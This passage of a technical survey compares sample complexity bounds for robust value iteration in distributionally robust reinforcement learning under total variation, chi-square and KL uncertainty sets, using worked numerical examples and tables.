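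A smaller range of values, M−m, means less variance to estimate. Shi and colleagues showed that the discounted sum of the standard deviations of the next-state value over a run is at most √(8(M−m))/(γ(1−γ)). Dividing this bound by √N and setting the result equal to ε gives N of order (M−m)/((1−γ)²ε²). This is the ordinary cubic rate, 1/((1−γ)³ε²), when the range is 1/(1−γ), and the robust rate, 1/(c_r(1−γ)²ε²), when the range is about 1/c_r.

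For the lower bound, they constructed problems in which an agent starts in a state without rewards and tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. One of two actions succeeds with a probability p slightly above max{1−γ, c_r}, and the other with probability p − Δ. Learning which action is better takes about p/Δ² samples. If Δ is of order (1−γ)·max{1−γ, c_r}·ε, the wrong choice lowers the robust value by more than ε, and substituting this Δ into p/Δ² gives the rate above. The value of p has to change with the radius because nature can subtract c_r from it. Yang and colleagues had used one example for all radii, which made their lower bound too low.

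In the running example with c_r = 0.4, the leading term falls from 640,000 samples per pair to 250, a factor of 2,560. This factor compares orders of growth and leaves out constants and logarithms. With the constants from the newer proof included, its bound is about 6×10⁸ samples per pair, almost as many as Theorem 1 requires. The advantage appears only with more states or a longer horizon. The newer guarantee also covers only ε up to 1/√(max{1−γ, c_r}), while Theorem 1 covers the full range.

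The claim that robust learning is "easier" here also depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. An error of 1 is a tenth of the ordinary range but almost half of the robust one. Limiting the error to a tenth of the robust range requires an ε of about 0.22, which raises the leading term to about 5,300 samples per pair, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary problem at ε = 1. Because nature can move the agent to the worst state, policies differ less in value, so a given ε excludes fewer of them.

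### Chi-square: often harder

The chi-square case took longer. The April 2024 revision of Shi and colleagues' preprint gives an upper bound of |S||A|(1+c_r)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which removes the factor |S| but keeps the fourth power of the horizon even for tiny radii. Chen and colleagues, in their monograph of November 2026, give a tighter one,

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²) · (1 + max{√c_r, c_r}/(1−γ)),

and a lower bound that has c_r in place of the maximum. They credit both to the 2023 preprint and a 2026 version of the same work. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, credit Shi and colleagues with the same pair of bounds.

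The upper and lower bounds agree for radii below about (1−γ)² and above about 1. In between, they differ by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)), or about 3 at γ = 0.9. The table compares the leading terms in the running example, again without constants and logarithms.

| Samples per state-action pair, c_r = 0.4 | Total variation | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| REVI, original analysis | 640,000 | 896,000 |
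| REVI, best current analysis | 250 | 7,300 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 250 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lower bound never falls below the ordinary rate, and it grows in proportion to c_r once the radius exceeds 1−γ. Yang and colleagues' earlier lower bound fell as the radius grew, which is the wrong trend for chi-square. The journal abstract of *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* states without qualification that the chi-square complexity "far exceeds" the ordinary one. That is true for large radii, but the two rates are the same for radii below about (1−γ)².

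Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the shape of the sets. A total variation set has almost the same shape wherever its centre lies, so an error in the estimated model causes an error of roughly the same size in the worst-case mean. The shape of a chi-square set depends strongly on its centre, which can magnify the error.

The effect is clearest for rare events. Suppose an action leads to a disastrous state with nominal probability p = 0.01, and 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.011. With a total variation radius of 0.4, the worst-case probability of disaster moves from 0.41 to 0.411, so the error stays at 0.001. Under chi-square with the same radius, the worst-case probability is p + √(c_r p(1−p)), which moves from about 0.073 to 0.077, so the error is about four times as large. This factor grows as p shrinks, because the slope of the square root grows like 1/√p.

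In ordinary learning, rare events cause little trouble because the typical error in the estimated frequency of an event with probability p is only about √(p/N). Under chi-square, the worst-case probability becomes more sensitive to p as p shrinks, so its error is about √c_r/(2√N) however small p is, as long as the event is common enough to show up in the samples. The cubic rate of ordinary learning relies on the one-step errors being small wherever the variance is small, and this fails for the chi-square set.

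For chi-square radii of order 1 or more, Panaganti and Kalathil's rate therefore has the right dependence on the horizon, the radius and ε, and only the factor |S| is unnecessary.

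## The KL bound and its exponential factor

For KL sets, Panaganti and Kalathil's Theorem 3 gives the same guarantee as the theorems for the other two distances, with the same number of passes K, if

N ≥ 8γ²|S| / (c_r²(1−γ)⁴ε²) · exp( (2λ_kl+4) / (λ_kl(1−γ)) ) · log( 9|S||A| / (δλ_kl(1−γ)) ),

where λ_kl is a positive number that depends on the problem. Take the running example again, with γ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.4, and let λ_kl = 1. Leaving out the exponential, the formula gives about 3.4×10⁸ samples per state-action pair, half of what Theorem 1 requires. The exponential is e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, and raises the requirement to about 4×10³⁴.

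The paper's summary table gives the factor as exp(1/(1−γ)), which would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in the example. The table omits a constant from the exponent, which makes a large difference. The exponent in the theorem is (2 + 4/λ_kl)/(1−γ), which is more than 20 in the example however large λ_kl is.

An earlier bound for KL sets had the same weakness, hidden in an unspecified constant C. *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies learning from a fixed dataset and proves that the policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n with n data points. Yang and colleagues give the constant in that bound as exp(1/(β(1−γ))), where β is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula. Panaganti and Kalathil presented Theorem 3 as more precise because it shows how the bound depends on the horizon. But λ_kl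 plays much the same role as β, so a user still can't work out how many samples to draw.

### Where the exponent comes from

In the dual formula, the worst-case mean depends on the nominal distribution only through λ log E[exp(−V/λ)]. The estimation error is therefore λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated average of exp(−V/λ) to the true average. If the true average is tiny, a small absolute error changes this ratio a lot. The proof in the paper's appendix bounds the true average from below by exp(−1/(λ_kl(1−γ))), its value if every next state had the maximum value, 1/(1−γ), and λ were as small as the proof allows. In the example this lower bound is e⁻¹⁰. Since N grows with the square of the error, the bound multiplies the sample size by e²⁰.

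The rest comes from the covering argument, which here needs a grid for λ as well as V. According to the proof, moving to the nearest grid point multiplies the error by at most exp(η/(1−γ)) · exp(η/λ_kl), where η is the covering radius, which Panaganti and Kalathil set to 1.

| Source of the exponent | General form | At γ = 0.9, λ_kl = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the average of exp(−V/λ) | 2/(λ_kl(1−γ)) | 20 |
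| Grid for λ | 2/(1−γ) | 20 |
| Grid for V | 2/λ_kl, rounded up to 2/(λ_kl(1−γ)) | 2, rounded up to 20 |

Setting η = 1−γ instead of 1 would reduce the two grids' combined factor from e⁴⁰ to about 9. The finer grids would add only log(1/η²), about 4.6, to a logarithm already near 14.

However, the multiplication step does not hold in general. The error is a sum of positive and negative terms, which can cancel exactly at the grid point but not at the point next to it. The error is then zero at the first point and nonzero at the second, so no multiple of the first bounds the second. A correct version adds a term proportional to η. In the example, keeping that term small requires η to be about 10⁻⁹, which raises the logarithm from about 14 to 55. The exponent still falls from 60 to 20, so two thirds of the original exponent come from a coarse grid and rounding.

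The factor 1/c_r² also comes from the proof, which bounds the λ in front of the logarithm by its largest possible value, 1/(c_r(1−γ)), but uses the smallest λ inside the exponential. The bound therefore grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, even though the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The unknown λ_kl

Panaganti and Kalathil define λ_kl as half of λ*, the λ that attains the maximum in the dual formula. Both depend on the radius, the nominal probabilities and V, but the learner knows only the radius in advance.

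Adding a constant to every entry of V leaves λ* unchanged, and multiplying V by a constant multiplies λ* by the same constant. So λ_kl measures the spread of the next-state values. For the earlier action with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, and a radius of 0.1, λ* is about 9.15 and λ_kl is about 4.6. The exponential factor is then about 3×10¹² at γ = 0.9. If the states were worth 1, 0.5 and 0, any estimation error would be a tenth as large, but the factor would rise to about 4×10⁴⁶.

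This causes a gap in the proof, which takes a maximum over all value vectors V with entries of size at most 1/(1−γ). Some of these vectors have almost equal entries, and for them λ_kl can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem treats λ_kl as one fixed number, but no single positive value works for all of these vectors.

The formula in the main text is also incomplete. In the appendix, N must be at least the largest of three numbers. The main text gives only one of them, with a 9 in the logarithm where the appendix has 18. The other two come from a lemma by Zhou and colleagues and ensure that the best λ for the estimated problem is in the same range as the best λ for the true problem.

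One of them applies when λ* = 0, which happens if the worst next state has a nominal probability p of at least exp(−c_r). It is proportional to 1/(p − exp(−c_r))², so it grows without bound as p approaches exp(−c_r). It also requires roughly enough samples for the rarest next-state value to appear once. The other applies when λ* > 0. It contains another exponential factor, exp(2/(λ_kl(1−γ))), and grows further if the dual objective is nearly flat around its maximum.

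### From the horizon to the rarest transition

A different lower bound on the average removes both the exponential and λ_kl. Let V_min be the value of the worst next state reachable under the nominal model. Multiplying both the estimated and the true average by exp(V_min/λ) leaves their ratio unchanged, and the worst state then contributes its full nominal probability to the true average. The scaled true average is therefore at least p_min, the smallest positive transition probability, for every λ. With p_min = 0.1, the sample size contains a factor of 1/p_min² = 100 instead of the factor of at least e²⁰ in Theorem 3.

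Yang and colleagues obtained a bound of this kind,

|S|²|A| / (c_r² p_min² (1−γ)⁴ε²),

up to logarithms. They traced the dependence on p_min to the logarithm of an average and thought it unavoidable. They also wrote that the result of Zhou and colleagues had left readers with the misconception that robust problems are exponentially harder than ordinary ones.

Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave two KL bounds for problems with H steps. One still has an exponential factor, exp(O(H)), and the other has a factor of 1/p_min². Both grow in proportion to |S| instead of |S|². They also ran their algorithm with a KL set on the Gambler's Problem, which the 2022 paper had not done, and found that it converged as the number of samples grew.

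*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) reduced 1/p_min² to 1/p_min and removed the extra |S|. One factor of 1/p_min is unnecessary because the sampling error, about √(p/N), is smaller for rare events. The bound still had c_r² in the denominator.

Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the radius and obtained

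|S||A| / (p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²)

for every radius. Their uncertainty sets link nature's choices for the different actions in a state. They give the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. With separate choices for each action, nature could answer a large order with low demand and a small order with high demand, which gives it unrealistic power.

Wang and colleagues treat this as the best bound before their own, which returns to separate choices for each state-action pair. Their algorithm is REVI under another name, and the improvement comes from relating the error of the worst-case mean to the variance of the values under the worst-case transitions. For radii up to 1 they proved an upper bound of

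|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²) · ( min{exp(2c_r/p_min), 1 + 2√c_r/p_min, 2/p_min} + √c_r/(1−γ) ),

again up to constants and logarithms.

In the running example with p_min = 0.1, the leading term per state-action pair is 4×10⁸ for Yang and colleagues, 625,000 for Shi and Chi, 100,000 for Li and colleagues and about 6,300 for Wang and colleagues. Their lower bound is about 4,000 in the same units, and ordinary learning needs 1,000.

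### How the cost changes with the radius

The bounds simplify when p_min is at least 1−γ, as in the example. The table lists them for this case as multiples of the ordinary rate, |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²), omitting constants and logarithms.

| Radius | In the example | Upper bound | Lower bound | Largest gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to (1−γ)² | up to 0.01 | 1 | 1 | none |
| (1−γ)² to 1−γ | 0.01 to 0.1 | √c_r/(1−γ) | 1 | 3.2 |
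| 1−γ to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | √c_r/(1−γ) | c_r/(1−γ) | 3.2 |
| 1 to log(1/p_min) | 1 to 2.3 | exp(c_r)/(1−γ) | exp(c_r)/(1−γ) | none |

For any p_min, the ordinary rate holds when the radius is below min{(1−γ)², p_min}. Wang and colleagues were the first to prove this for KL sets. Shi and Chi gave the lower bound for radii below 1−γ. For radii above 1−γ, the new lower bounds cover only very accurate policies, with ε below about 0.003 in the example at a radius of 0.4.

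As the radius approaches log(1/p_min), the upper bound climbs to 100 times the ordinary rate, or 100,000 samples per pair at ε = 1. This is also what the formula of Li and colleagues gives at every radius. Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), about 2.3 in the example, the sample complexity drops to

|S||A| / p_min,

up to logarithms, or about 10 samples per pair, and no longer depends on ε or the horizon.

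A distribution with all its probability on one state is at a KL distance of log(1/p) from the nominal one, where p is that state's nominal probability. Once the radius is at least log(1/p_min), the uncertainty set includes a distribution that sends the agent to the worst reachable next state with certainty, so the worst-case mean is the lowest value among the reachable states. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a known problem, worst-path reinforcement learning, and take the sample complexity from earlier work on it.

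In this regime the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. In the example each pair has at most 10 of them, because none has a probability below 0.1. About 103 draws per pair are enough to see all of them, for all 256 pairs, with 95 per cent probability. Just below the threshold, nature has to leave a little probability on the better states. The amount depends on the nominal probabilities, and estimating those accurately takes far more samples.

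REVI does not automatically benefit from the drop at the threshold itself. If the estimated probability of the worst state is slightly too low, the estimated uncertainty set no longer includes the distribution that puts all its probability on that state. To benefit, REVI would have to use the lowest observed value directly, which requires knowing that the radius is large enough. A policy for this regime is extremely cautious, because it is computed as though every action led to the worst possible outcome.

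When p_min is smaller than 1−γ, the bounds can be much further apart. At γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.001 and a radius just below 0.1, the upper bound is about 300 times the lower one. The introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper gives a general limit of max{1/(1−γ), (1−γ)/p_min} on this ratio, which equals 100 here, but their detailed tables show the larger gap.

### Why rare transitions are expensive

A KL set can include models in which rare events are far more common than under the nominal model. In the earlier example of a disastrous state with nominal probability 0.01 and a radius of 0.4, the worst-case probability was about 0.073 under chi-square, and it is 0.19 under KL. If the nominal probability is 0.0001, the worst case is 0.0064 under chi-square and 0.071 under KL, which is more than 700 times the nominal value. Raising a small probability p to q requires a KL radius of about q·log(q/p),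 which increases slowly as p shrinks, while the chi-square distance is about (q−p)²/p, which increases much faster.

When nature raises the event's probability, it also magnifies errors in the estimate of that probability. Under KL, a small error in the estimate changes the worst-case probability by about 6 times as much when the nominal probability is 0.01, and by about 107 times as much when it is 0.0001. The typical estimation error is only ten times smaller at 0.0001, so the error in the worst-case probability nearly doubles. At a nominal probability of one in a million, that error is almost seven times as large as at 0.01, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 45 times as many samples. Under chi-square, the greater sensitivity and the smaller sampling error roughly cancel.

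No better algorithm can avoid this cost entirely. For p_min up to 1/8 and radii between 1−γ and log(1/p_min), Wang and colleagues proved a second lower bound of order

c_r²|S||A| / ((1−γ)²p_min ε²).

At γ = 0.9 and a radius of 1, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound in the table once p_min falls below about 0.004. Since p_min is the minimum over the whole nominal model, a single very rare transition is enough to raise the upper bound for every state-action pair.
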